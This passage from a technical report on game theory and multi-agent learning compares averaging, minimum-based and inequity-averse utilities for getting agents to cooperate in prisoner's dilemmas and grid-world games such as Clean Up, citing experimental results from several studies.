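The numerator is what a player gains by defecting, and the denominator is what the pair loses. In the running example these are 1 and 2, so the selfishness level is 1/2. An agent with α = 1/2 gives its own payoff a weight of 1.5 and the other's a weight of 0.5. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are 3/4 and 1/4, the same as before. As α grows without bound, the agent approaches pure averaging.

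Whether the two measures agree depends on the payoffs. P does not appear in the formula, so raising it to 3.5 leaves the selfishness level at 1/2, even though mutual defection is then also an equilibrium, and remains one for averaging agents. If T is 8 instead, the denominator is negative and the formula no longer applies. The total is now highest when one player defects and the other cooperates, so α only has to stop the exploited player from defecting as well. Defecting would gain that player 1 but reduce the pair's total by 5, so the selfishness level is 1/5. Willis and colleagues object that making a good outcome an equilibrium isn't enough, because players may pick different equilibria or doubt that the others will do their part. Dominance is the safer standard for a designer who doesn't know what the partner will do.

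The two measures seem to disagree about larger groups. Apt and Schäfer consider n players who each pay a cost c to cooperate, and each cooperator gives a benefit b to every other player. The selfishness level is then

c/(b(n − 1) − c),

which falls as the group grows, so they conclude that the dilemma becomes less acute. In one of the n-player games that Willis and colleagues study, the self-interest level falls as the group grows, which means that cooperation becomes harder to secure. Writing c and b as above, with b now the total benefit that a cooperator provides, their level is b/(b + c(n − 1)).

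The difference comes partly from the games and partly from the scales. In the first game, a cooperator does more good in a larger group because each additional player receives the full b. In the second, more people share a fixed benefit. We can calculate both measures for both games using the running example's cost of 1 and benefit of 3.

| Players | Each other player receives 3: α | Each other player receives 3: s | Others split 3 between them: α | Others split 3 between them: s |
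|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| 10 | 1/26 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

For each game, there is one scale, either α or s, on which the game looks equally hard at every group size. α is the weight an agent adds for the group's total payoff, and s is the fraction of its concern that it keeps for itself. When the benefit is split, an agent must give each other player's payoff a third of the weight it gives its own, whatever the group size. In a group of ten, the nine other players' payoffs together get three times the weight of the agent's own, so s falls to 1/4.

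Players can sometimes share less and still make cooperation worthwhile, depending on the game's structure. Willis and colleagues describe three players in a circle, where each player's cooperation gives 3 to the next player and nothing to the third. Each player can keep at most 3/5 of its payoff if it shares the rest equally with both others, but 3/4, as in the two-player game, if it shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits it.

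### Training agents on shared rewards

Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer tried a reward of this kind in 2018. According to Willis and colleagues, they added a "prosocial" term proportional to the group's mean reward, which helped learning agents reach the better equilibrium of the stag hunt. The coordination game from the start of the report, in which exploiting a cooperator yields 3 instead of 5, may show why. A selfish agent should cooperate in that game only if its partner does so more than half the time. An averaging agent gets 2 whether one player defects or both do, so cooperating makes no difference if its partner defects and gains it 2 if its partner cooperates. It should therefore cooperate if there is any chance that its partner will.

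Later experiments measured how much sharing learners need in Markov games with many steps. In a Markov game, the players' actions change the state of the world and so affect what happens next. Cooperation in these longer games is a pattern of behaviour rather than a single action. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) used three environments from Melting Pot, a suite of grid worlds for testing groups of agents. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left in a patch and never grow back once the patch is empty. In Clean Up, seven agents also pick apples, but the apples grow only while someone keeps a nearby river clean, and cleaning earns nothing.

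Each agent had its own neural network and learned by proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. The researchers first trained the agents selfishly, starting with one and adding the others gradually. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four managed the apples well, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches bare. The researchers then lowered the retained share in steps, with 9,000 episodes of 2,000 moves at each step, and repeated everything with five random seeds. They started from selfish agents because, if agents that have learned to defect still move to cooperation, cooperation is probably not just one of several equilibria. The table shows the group's mean total reward near the point of change.

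| Retained share s | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

Willis and colleagues defined the self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward each agent could keep without making the total reward statistically worse than the best total. It was between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. Under full averaging, each of the seven agents would keep 1/7 of its own reward, or about 0.14, so in both games the agents could keep about twice that. One agent in Clean Up became a full-time cleaner, picking no apples and receiving only its share of the others' harvest.

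The estimate for Commons Harvest rests on a large jump, from 295 to 540. The estimate for Clean Up is less secure, because the result at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, which counted as worse under the chosen cutoff of 0.1 but would not have under the more usual 0.05. The share also fell during a single long training run, so agents at lower shares had trained for longer. A second experiment helps address this problem by taking new agents that had learned the environment alone and training them together at one fixed share from the start. Selfish agents did not learn to cooperate in either game, and agents at the estimated self-interest level did best, ahead of agents that shared everything. Agents with a slightly larger share also learned to cooperate, but more slowly, so the measured level is a limit only for agents that have already learned to be selfish.

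In the third environment, Externality Mushrooms, sharing slightly lowered the total. Willis and colleagues then mixed cooperative and selfish policies in different proportions and found that the total was highest when one of the five agents defected. The game violated the same condition as the matrix game with T = 8.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, ran a broader comparison with faster versions of such environments. They varied the weight an agent gives each other player's reward relative to its own, from 0 for selfish agents to 1 for a common reward. For two players, ratios of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 correspond to retained shares of 4/5, 2/3 and 4/7. These are the mean returns in seven of their nine environments:

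| Environment | Selfish | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

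The game Coins allows a direct check of the theory. Two agents pick up coins, and each coin has one agent's colour. An agent gets 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. At a ratio of 0.25, taking the other agent's coin is still worth 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to the agent that takes it, and at 0.5 it is worth nothing. The returns fit the theory closely. They were well below the maximum at 0.25 and almost at the maximum at 0.5, where an agent has nothing to gain from the steps it uses to take the other agent's coin.

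In the arena version of the prisoner's dilemma, agents walk around collecting "cooperate" or "defect" tokens and earn payoffs from a standard payoff matrix when they meet. Some sharing clearly helped. It is less certain that a ratio of 0.5 is better than a common reward, because the returns were 260 (standard deviation 23) and 227 (standard deviation 17). The same pattern is much stronger in Clean Up, where the return at 0.5 was nearly twice the return with a common reward. With seven agents, a ratio of 0.5 means that each agent keeps 0.25 of its own reward, the same share at which Willis and colleagues measured their best result in Clean Up.

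The two studies agree less well elsewhere. In the open version of Commons Harvest, returns kept improving up to a common reward, whereas the Melting Pot agents levelled off at a ratio of 0.4. Part of the difference comes from the cutoff, since Guo and colleagues looked for the smallest ratio that reached 95% of the best return, and 0.75 fell just short at about 94%. Sharing also helped in Mushrooms, where it had not helped the Melting Pot agents. The two versions have somewhat different rules, and the Melting Pot agents learned to eat mushrooms that benefit the group even while selfish, because eating one makes more of its kind grow. The right amount of sharing therefore depends on the training as well as the payoffs, so a value that works in one implementation may not work in another.

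### Why a shared reward is hard to learn from

Agents sometimes do better with less averaging, even though averaging aligns their interests completely. Guo and colleagues point to two problems. One is *credit assignment*, or working out which action produced a reward. When everyone receives the same reward, an agent can't easily tell what its own action contributed. The other is the *lazy agent*, which collects its share of the group's reward without having learned to do anything useful.

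The first problem grows with the number of players, as in the game where each cooperator gives up 1 and the others split a benefit of 3. Suppose that every other player cooperates at random half the time. In a pair, an agent's switch to cooperation raises the average by 1, and the partner's choices add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a group of seven, the switch raises the average by only 2/7, about 0.29, and the other six players' choices add random variation with a standard deviation of about 0.35. The agent therefore needs about six times as many rounds as in the pair to detect the benefit of its cooperation with the same confidence.

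An agent's own payoff shows the effect of its choice more clearly as the group grows. In a pair, defecting gains the agent 1, but the partner's choice moves the payoff by 1.5 in either direction. In a group of seven, defecting still gains 1, but the variation from the others falls to about 0.61 because each of them matters less. The average is the clearer signal for two players but the less clear one for more than four, and a learner in a large group can find out that defection raises its own payoff long before it could find out that cooperation raises the average.

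Delay makes learning even harder in the grid worlds. Cleaning the river increases everyone's harvest only later, after many other things have happened. Even selfish agents had this difficulty with the mushrooms. When Willis and colleagues trained them without adding players gradually, the agents settled on the mushrooms that reward only the eater, although each would have earned more in the long run by switching.

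A lazy agent differs from an ordinary free-rider, which maximises its own utility by leaving the cleaning to others. An averaging agent has no reason to free-ride, because anything it adds to the total also raises its own utility. But if six others are already picking apples, it receives a steady reward while standing still, and its learning rule reinforces whatever it was doing when the reward arrived. If its first attempts at harvesting get in the others' way, the reward drops, and it learns to stay idle. The full-time cleaner looks similar if one counts only the apples it picks, but its cleaning gives the others more to pick.

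Keeping some self-interest may help with both problems. In Clean Up with a common reward, each apple raises an agent's utility by 1/7, whoever picks it. With a retained share of 0.25, an apple the agent picks itself is worth 0.25 and one picked by another agent is worth 0.125, so the agent can more easily tell which of its actions find food. Willis and colleagues suggest that this probably explains their results, but they did not test it separately.

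The advantage should not be expected in the plain matrix game, where agents have no skill to learn and only choose whether to cooperate. In the running example, an agent gains 3 − 4s by cooperating, which is 1 under averaging but only 0.04 at a share of 0.74. A gain of 0.04 is enough to make cooperation dominant, but a learner could take a very long time to notice it. A designer who wants two simple learners to cooperate should therefore keep the share well below the limit of 3/4, even though an agent that knew the payoffs would cooperate at any share below that limit.

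Another option is to keep the common reward and change the learning algorithm. Guo and colleagues tested two methods that use information about the whole group during training. The first splits the group's estimated value into a sum of contributions from individual agents. It beat selfish training in several environments but did poorly in the harder ones, where the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do. The second trains each agent using an evaluator that receives every agent's observations. It did well in Clean Up and Mushrooms, but in Gift Refinement and one version of Commons Harvest it did worse than agents that learned separately from the same common reward.

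## Agents that maximise the smaller of the two payoffs

An agent that maximises the smaller of the two payoffs values mutual cooperation at 4, mutual defection at 2, and an outcome that pays 5 and 1 at 1, whichever player gets the 5. It has no reason to cooperate with a partner that always defects, because cooperating would lower the smaller payoff from 2 to 1. An averaging agent cooperates even with that partner, because the partner gains more than the agent loses. When both players maximise the smaller payoff, each outcome is again worth the same to both.

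| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 4 | 1 |
| Row defects | 1 | 2 |

Row should match Column's move, since cooperating gives Row a utility of 4 rather than 1 if Column cooperates, and defecting gives 2 rather than 1 if Column defects. This is a coordination game, with one equilibrium in which both cooperate and another in which both defect, so Row needs some idea of what Column will do.

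If Column cooperates with probability p, cooperating gives Row 1 + 3p on average and defecting gives 2 − p. Cooperating is better when p is above 1/4. In general, the comparison is

pR + (1 − p)S > pS + (1 − p)P,

which rearranges to

p > (P − S)/(R + P − 2S).

When only one player defects, the smaller payoff is S however large T is, so agents that maximise the smaller payoff don't need the condition 2R > T + S.

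The table compares the two designs on the four sets of payoffs used earlier.

| T, R, P, S | An averaging agent cooperates if | A minimum-based agent cooperates if |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 2, 1 | always | p is above 0.25 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | always | p is above 0.25 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | p is below 0.83 | p is above 0.25 |
| 5, 4, 3.5, 1 | p is above 0.33 | p is above 0.45 |

With T = 8, minimum-based agents still do best by matching each other's moves. With P = 3.5, a minimum-based agent must be more confident than an averaging agent that its partner will cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile, because its utility doesn't count the 5 that a defecting partner would earn.

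Ignoring T can be wasteful. If T were 500 and the partner were certain to defect, the agent could cooperate, losing 1 but raising the partner's payoff by 498. An averaging agent would do so, but a minimum-based agent would defect and leave both players with 2. However, a selfish partner cannot exploit a minimum-based agent that expects it to defect. In the running example, both players defect and get 2 each. If the partner is an averaging agent, cooperation is its dominant strategy, so a minimum-based agent that knows this cooperates too and both get 4.

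### Why mutual cooperation is the safer equilibrium

When two minimum-based agents meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets 1 instead of 2, while one that defects against a cooperator gets 1 instead of 4, a loss three times as large. An agent with no idea what its partner will do should therefore cooperate. If it considers both choices equally likely, its expected utility is 2.5 from cooperating and 1.5 from defecting.

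In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if its action does better against a partner who chooses either action with equal probability. Under minimum-based utility, mutual cooperation is risk-dominant in every prisoner's dilemma. Defecting when the partner cooperates loses R − S, and cooperating when the partner defects loses P − S. Because R is always greater than P, the first loss is larger, and the belief threshold is always below 1/2.

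In many coordination games, the equilibrium with the highest payoff is not the risk-dominant one. In a stag hunt, for example, a hunter who stays out of the joint hunt is safe whatever the other does. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma with minimum-based utility lacks that safety, because exploiting a cooperator is as bad as being exploited. Mutual cooperation is therefore both the risk-dominant equilibrium and the one with the highest payoff. This matters for learning because, as Garrido-Merchán notes, learners that act independently and with some randomness tend to settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium even when another has a higher payoff.

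The learners' starting behaviour still matters. Two memoryless learners that begin by choosing at random will find that cooperating brings more than defecting, and both will shift towards it. If two learners have already settled into mutual defection and each picks at random in one round in twenty, each cooperates in only one round in forty, far below the required one in four. Their estimates settle near 1.08 for cooperating and 1.98 for defecting, so they keep defecting unless they happen to try cooperation together.

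One such lucky round is enough under the same condition as for selfish learners, αR + (1 − α)S ≥ P, because the utilities in it are unchanged. The difference is in how the agents learn from exploiting a cooperator afterwards. In the earlier example, doing so once raised the selfish learner's estimate for defecting from 2 to 3.2, with α = 0.4. With minimum-based utility, it lowers the estimate to 1.6. Minimum-based learners can therefore find it as hard as selfish ones to start cooperating, but they have no incentive to stop. A designer can make cooperation more likely to start by having both agents explore heavily at first.

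### Concern for the worst off

Researchers usually trace this utility to the American political philosopher John Rawls. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024) takes it from his 1958 article "Justice as Fairness". On its reading of Rawls, if a society distributes things unequally and this doesn't benefit everyone, the people who benefit least should have priority. The resulting rule is called *maximin*, short for maximising the minimum. Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to single moves in a game extends it.

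Game theorists also use "maximin" for the strategy that guarantees a player its security level, the highest payoff it can be sure of whatever its opponent does. This strategy maximises the minimum payoff over the opponent's actions, whereas Rawls's maximin takes the minimum over people.

In economics, a *welfare function* gives an outcome a single score for the whole group. An outcome's utilitarian welfare is the sum of the payoffs, and its egalitarian welfare is the smallest payoff. The name "egalitarian" is misleading, because the minimum doesn't reward equality as such. Payoffs of 4 and 9 score the same as 4 and 4, and both score higher than 3 and 3.

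Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, use "egalitarianism" for a rule that rewards equality by penalising each player's distance from the average. In the prisoner's dilemma, that rule scores mutual cooperation and mutual defection the same, since the gap between the players is zero in both. An agent that cared only about equality would match its partner's action but have no preference between the two outcomes. An agent that maximises the smaller payoff also wants to match, but it prefers mutual cooperation, where both players get 4, to mutual defection, where both get 2.

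### When the payoffs are in different units

Averages and minima both compare one player's payoff with another's, so the result can depend on how someone wrote the payoffs down. Suppose player 1's payoffs are in dollars and player 2's are in dimes, so that player 2's numbers are ten times as large. Nothing about the game has changed, and defection still earns each player more whatever the other does. But a designer who overlooks the units will calculate these utilities:

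| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 4, 40 | 22 | 4 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 1, 50 | 25.5 | 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5, 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Defects | Defects | 2, 20 | 11 | 2 |

The average is now highest when player 2 exploits player 1. Two agents that maximise the average reach this outcome, because cooperation is dominant for player 1 and defection is dominant for player 2. The minimum is highest when player 1 exploits player 2. Player 1's number is the smaller one in every row, so two agents that maximise the minimum both maximise player 1's payoff. Player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates, which leaves player 2 with 10 dimes, its worst possible payoff.

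Small errors in the exchange rate do no harm in this game. If player 2's numbers are k times too large, mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium for averaging agents up to k = 3 and for minimum-based agents up to k = 4. When k is between 2 and 4, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium for minimum-based agents, because player 2 does better by cooperating whatever player 1 does.

The minimum also depends on where each player's scale starts. If player 2 receives a fixed fee of 10 on top of its original payoffs, every average rises by 5 and averaging agents behave as before. But player 1's payoff becomes the smaller one in every outcome, so minimum-based agents again let player 1 exploit player 2. A designer who uses the average needs to know how much a gain to one player is worth compared with a gain to the other, and using the minimum also requires knowing which player is worse off.

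Payoffs in dollars and dimes can be compared by converting one unit into the other. For goods with no exchange rate, a common remedy is to rescale each player's payoffs so that the player's worst outcome is 0 and best is 1. The running example's payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1 then become 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0 for both players, whatever the original units, so the belief threshold is again 1/4.

Rescaling assumes that the difference between the worst and best outcomes matters equally to both players. If player 1 is playing for pocket money and player 2 for its rent, this assumption is false, and rescaling hides how much more player 2 has at stake. The result also depends on which outcomes the designer includes. Suppose player 2 gets a third action that would give it −19 and that it would never choose, while player 1's range stays the same. Player 2's scale now runs from −19 to 5, so its payoff of 1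 becomes 0.83 instead of 0. The smaller rescaled payoff is then 0.83 when player 1 exploits player 2 and 0.75 when both cooperate. Adding an unused action would therefore make minimum-based agents choose exploitation over mutual cooperation.

Another remedy is to measure each player's gain over mutual defection. With dollars and dimes, mutual cooperation then gives gains of 2 and 20, and mutual defection gives 0 and 0. Whatever the units, the smaller gain is positive for mutual cooperation, zero for mutual defection and negative when one player exploits the other, because the exploited player does worse than under mutual defection. This restores both equilibria of the original minimum-based game. However, the belief thresholds still depend on the units. Player 1 should cooperate if the probability that player 2 cooperates is above 1/13, while for player 2 the probability that player 1 cooperates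 must be above 10/13. This method also treats mutual defection as a fair starting point, which it may not be if one player was already much poorer.

Comparing payoffs by their ratios makes their units irrelevant. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) give each agent the logarithm of its own payoff plus a weight times the logarithm of the other's. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium if the weight is at least log(T/R)/log(R/S), which is about 0.16 in the running example. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten adds a constant to each agent's utility, which doesn't change their preferences. The zero point still matters, since adding 10 to every payoff raises the required weight to about 0.29.

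An agent that gives both payoffs equal weight and maximises their product is maximising what economists call Nash welfare. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2022) proposes four axioms for a fair objective and proves that only Nash welfare satisfies all of them, so maximising the smaller payoff violates at least one. How much this counts against maximising the smaller payoff depends on whether the designer accepts the axioms.

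### An automated researcher that optimised the minimum

Very few published experiments seem to train agents on the exact minimum of the two payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. The best evidence about which behaviour this utility function rewards comes from larger games, and the clearest comparison uses hand-written programs instead of trained agents.

In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, running as a coding agent, do the work of a researcher. It revised the instructions, feedback and helper functions given to a second language model, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote a program that controlled every player in a game. Claude Opus 4.6 tested each revision and kept it if the score improved. Depending on the run, the score was either the group's total reward per step or the worst-off player's return over an episode of 1,000 steps.

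The main game was a version of Clean Up with ten agents. An agent earns 1 for each apple it eats and loses 1 each time it uses the cleaning beam. The table gives averages over two runs for each objective, along with the starting point that Gallego designed by hand. An equality score of 1 means that all agents earned the same.

| Program writer | Objective | Total reward per step | Equality | Worst-off agent's return |
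|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Starting point | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini | Total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini | Minimum | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Sonnet | Starting point | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Sonnet | Total | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Sonnet | Minimum | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

With Gemini, the group's total was only about 1% lower when the researcher maximised the minimum payoff instead of the total. The average agent earned 316 in an episode instead of 320, but the worst-off agent earned 290 instead of losing 211. With Sonnet, the total fell by about 18%, which Gallego attributes to that model's greater difficulty in writing programs with complex coordination.

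In the best Gemini run for the total payoff, the program had the lowest-numbered agents clean all the time and added more when the river was dirtier. This kept the apples growing but left the permanent cleaners worse off. In the best Gemini run for the minimum payoff, three of the ten agents cleaned at a time and the roles changed every 50 steps, so each agent had cleaning duty for 300 of the 1,000 steps.

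Three of the four runs that maximised the minimum produced this kind of rotation. In the fourth, all ten agents started cleaning together when the waste rose above one level and went back to collecting apples when it fell below another. The worst-off agent in that run earned 200, more than the worst-off agent in the Sonnet run that used rotation. None of the four runs that maximised the total had a mechanism for sharing the cleaning fairly.

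Gallego gave the researcher model the same instructions for both objectives, except for the name of the score, and did not mention rotation. The researcher model discovered rotation itself, then wrote the formula almost word for word into its instructions for the second model. All the runs used the same researcher model, so another system might have found something else.

The other game, Gathering, didn't need a separate objective for fairness. Its four agents collect apples that reappear on a timer, and each can temporarily remove a rival by hitting it with a beam. When the researcher maximised the total, the worst-off agent already earned about 580 with either program writer, and equality was at least 0.96. Gallego concludes that fairness needs its own objective when cooperation reduces the rewards of the agents that provide it, but not when everyone faces the same temptation. Similarly,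 in the running example of the matrix game, the average and the minimum are both highest at mutual cooperation. They are highest at different outcomes only when the total is highest with one player cooperating and the other defecting, as with T = 8.

With a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, as the program writer, the total was surprisingly higher when the researcher maximised the minimum (1.71 per step) than when it maximised the total directly (0.87). Gallego suggests that the shared duties gave the weaker model a structure it couldn't produce on its own. There was only one run for each objective, so the difference could also be luck.

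These results show what a capable optimiser does when its goal is to maximise the minimum, but they don't show that separate agents would learn to do the same. One program controls all ten agents, so none of them can defect from the rotation, and Gallego says explicitly that this cooperation isn't an equilibrium among self-interested players. The minimum was also calculated from each agent's return over a whole episode. If it had been calculated at each step, it would usually have been −1 whenever an agent was cleaning, and the programs could hardly have done better than by never cleaning.

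### Why the better-off agent learns little

Using the minimum as the reward causes a further problem when agents learn separately. Suppose two agents collect apples, and one earns 300 in an episode and the other 100. If either agent finds a route that brings it 20 more apples, the average rises by 10. The minimum rises by 20 if the second agent finds the route, but doesn't change if the first does. The worse-off agent therefore gets a strong signal about its own skills, while the better-off agent gets none until its actions affect the other's return.

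The same thing appears in the *gradient*, the direction in which a learning algorithm changes an agent's policy to raise its score. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2020) writes the gradient of a welfare function as a weighted combination of the gradients of the agents' returns. Each weight is the rate at which welfare rises with that agent's return. With two agents, both weights are 1/2 if welfare is the average return, but if welfare is the minimum return, the worse-off agent has a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 0.

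*Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) gives a method for estimating this gradient. The method collects a batch of episodes, finds the agent with the lowest total return and uses only that agent's returns. If two agents earn nearly the same, either may have the lower total in a given batch by chance, so the training target can switch back and forth between them.

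The plain prisoner's dilemma avoids most of this difficulty. An agent's utility drops from 4 to 1 when it exploits a cooperator, which is a clearer signal than the drop from 4 to 3 when agents maximise the average payoff. The agents have no skills to learn and, unlike in Clean Up, each action affects the partner's payoff immediately.

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observed the problem in training. Their objective has a parameter α, unrelated to the learning rate. The objective is the sum of the returns when α is 0 and moves towards the minimum return as α grows without limit. An agent's influence on training is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its return to the power α. If two agents have returns of 300 and 100, the agent with 100 has three times the influence of the other at α = 1, about five times at 1.5 and about 59,000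 times at 10.

They tested only 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and at these values the objective is still far from the minimum payoff. Higher values mostly produced more equal harvests in Clean Up and Commons Harvest, but above 1, performance became much worse in some settings. At 1.5, the Clean Up harvest dropped sharply during training with one of their two algorithms. They explain that the worst learners dominate the objective, so if those agents explore badly or get stuck, the training signal becomes erratic for everyone. Smaller policy changes at each step helped only partly.

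### Rewarding learners for helping the worst off

Every agent can get a useful signal if it keeps its own reward and also receives a bonus for raising the minimum. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri used this approach with four agents that gathered berries. In one of their two scenarios, each agent could harvest only its own plot, some plots grew more berries than others, and agents could throw berries to one another. An agent received 0.4 extra when its action raised the lowest well-being in the group and lost 0.4 when it passed up a chance to do so. Well-being measured how long an agent could survive on its health and the berries it carried.

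With the bonus, the lowest well-being rose from 7.18 to 10.82 and the total from 51.5 to 59.8. The fewest berries any agent ate also rose, from 3.79 to 4.50, but this difference was not statistically significant. The bonus may not explain all of the improvement, because Woodgate and colleagues also cut the reward for eating or finding a berry from 1 to 0.8 for the agents with the bonus, to keep the total rewards comparable. Throwing a berry still earned 0.5, so it would have become relatively more attractive even without the bonus.

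Woodgate and Ajmeri later compared several such bonuses in a game where each agent can collect only berries of one colour and some colours are more plentiful. Each bonus depended on whether an action improved the score for one of four principles. One group of agents received the average of the four bonuses.

| Principle | Fewest berries held by any agent | Total berries |
|---|---|---|
| Own outcome | 2.06 | 69.12 |
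| Total | 1.96 | 77.14 |
| Minimum | 2.09 | 79.51 |
| Equality | 3.23 | 65.82 |
| All four combined | 2.81 | 78.64 |

Agents rewarded for raising the minimum barely raised it, from 2.06 to 2.09, but they collected the most berries in total. Agents rewarded for equality did much better for the worst off but collected the least overall. Woodgate and Ajmeri call these results preliminary and don't explain the pattern. One possible reason is that the signal recorded only whether the minimum rose, fell or stayed the same, so it gave agents no extra reason to help a lot rather than a little.

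## Utilities between the average and the minimum

An agent that maximises the average of both payoffs has no reason to exploit a cooperator, and neither does one that maximises the smaller payoff. But only the averaging agent cooperates with a defector. A designer can separately adjust how an agent treats cooperators and how it treats defectors by making its concern for the other player depend on which player is better off.

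Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, used a utility of this kind to describe how people behave in experiments. The other player's payoff gets a weight of ρ (rho) when the agent is ahead and σ (sigma) when it is behind, and the agent's own payoff gets the rest:

utility when ahead = (1 − ρ) × own payoff + ρ × other player's payoff

utility when behind = (1 − σ) × own payoff + σ × other player's payoff.

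With ρ = σ = 1/2, this utility is the average of the two payoffs. With ρ = 1 and σ = 0, the agent counts only the other's payoff when it is ahead and only its own when it is behind, so its utility is the minimum of the two.

### One condition for each weight

If both players get the same payoff, both formulas give that payoff, so mutual cooperation is still worth R and mutual defection P. An agent that defects against a cooperator is ahead, and its utility is T − ρ(T − S). Cooperating is at least as good when

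ρ ≥ (T − R)/(T − S).

This is also the condition for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium between two such agents. An agent that cooperates with a defector is behind, and its utility is S + σ(T − S). Defecting would give it P, so cooperating is a best reply only if

σ ≥ (P − S)/(T − S).

Both limits are 1/4 in the running example. An agent with a single retained share s has ρ = σ = 1 − s, so one number has to meet both conditions. With separate weights, ρ removes the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and σ determines whether the agent accepts being exploited.

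| | σ below 1/4 | σ above 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ below 1/4 | always defects | does the opposite of its partner |
| ρ above 1/4 | matches its partner | always cooperates |

An agent that matches its partner gains 4ρ − 1 by cooperating with a cooperator and loses 1 − 4σ by cooperating with a defector. It should therefore cooperate when the partner's probability of cooperating is above

(1 − 4σ)/(4ρ − 4σ).

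For the minimum, this is 1/4. If ρ stays at 1, raising σ lowers it to 1/16 at σ = 0.2 and to 1/76 at σ = 0.24. Even then, the agent would defect against a partner that never cooperated.

A very low threshold helps learners that are stuck in mutual defection. In the earlier example, minimum-based learners that cooperate in only one round in forty stay stuck, but with σ = 0.24 each learner would find by itself that cooperating gives it more utility. But a selfish learner exploring at the same rate also cooperates in one round in forty. A memoryless agent cannot tell this selfish learner from one that is stuck in defection, so it would cooperate with both and get a payoff of about 1 a round from the selfish one.

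A designer can also mix the two rules directly. Charness and Rabin score an outcome as δ times the smaller payoff plus 1 − δ times the sum of the payoffs (this δ is not a discount factor). In the running example, an outcome with one defector scores 6 − 5δ and mutual defection scores 4 − 2δ. Cooperation therefore stays dominant until δ passes 2/3, when mutual defection becomes a second equilibrium.

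### The weights that fit people's choices

Charness and Rabin had 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley make choices in 29 simple games for money. Some of these choices also arise in a prisoner's dilemma. In one game, a participant could take 700 and leave the other person 200, or give each of them 600. A player who knows the other will cooperate has this choice when T = 700, R = 600 and S = 200. Giving up the extra 100 is worthwhile if ρ is at least 1/5, and 73% of the participants gave it up.

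In another game, participants chose between 400 each and taking 375 so that the other person got 750. This is the choice against a known defector when P = 400, S = 375 and T = 750. Accepting the lower payoff requires a σ of at least 1/15, and about half of the participants accepted it. But each unit they gave up brought the other person 14, compared with only 3 in the running example. When the trade was the same as in the game with 600 each, giving up 100 so that the other person gained 400, but left the participant with less than the other person, only 33% accepted it.

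Across all the two-player games, the best-fitting weights were about 0.42 for ρ and 0.02 for σ, which was not reliably different from zero. With σ at zero, the utility is 0.58 times one's own payoff plus 0.42 times the smaller of the two payoffs. In the running example, people with the fitted weights would face a coordination game, and should cooperate if they thought their partner was more than 57% likely to cooperate. Charness and Rabin warn that the estimates depend on which games they chose, and a single pair of weights hides large differences between people.

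The weights also changed with the other person's behaviour. In one version of the game with 375 and 750, the other person had first turned down 550 each, and the share of participants willing to take 375 fell from 48% to 7% in Barcelona and from 50% to 18% in Berkeley. Charness and Rabin estimate that such misbehaviour lowers both weights by about 0.11, which would raise the confidence needed in the running example from 57% to 84%. Fixed weights omit this effect, so an agent with a σ of 1/3 will cooperate however often its partner has defected.

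### Inequity aversion

σ can also be negative, in which case the agent prefers a player who is ahead of it to earn less. The best-known utility of this kind comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. For two players it is

utility = own payoff − α × (amount the agent is behind) − β × (amount the agent is ahead),

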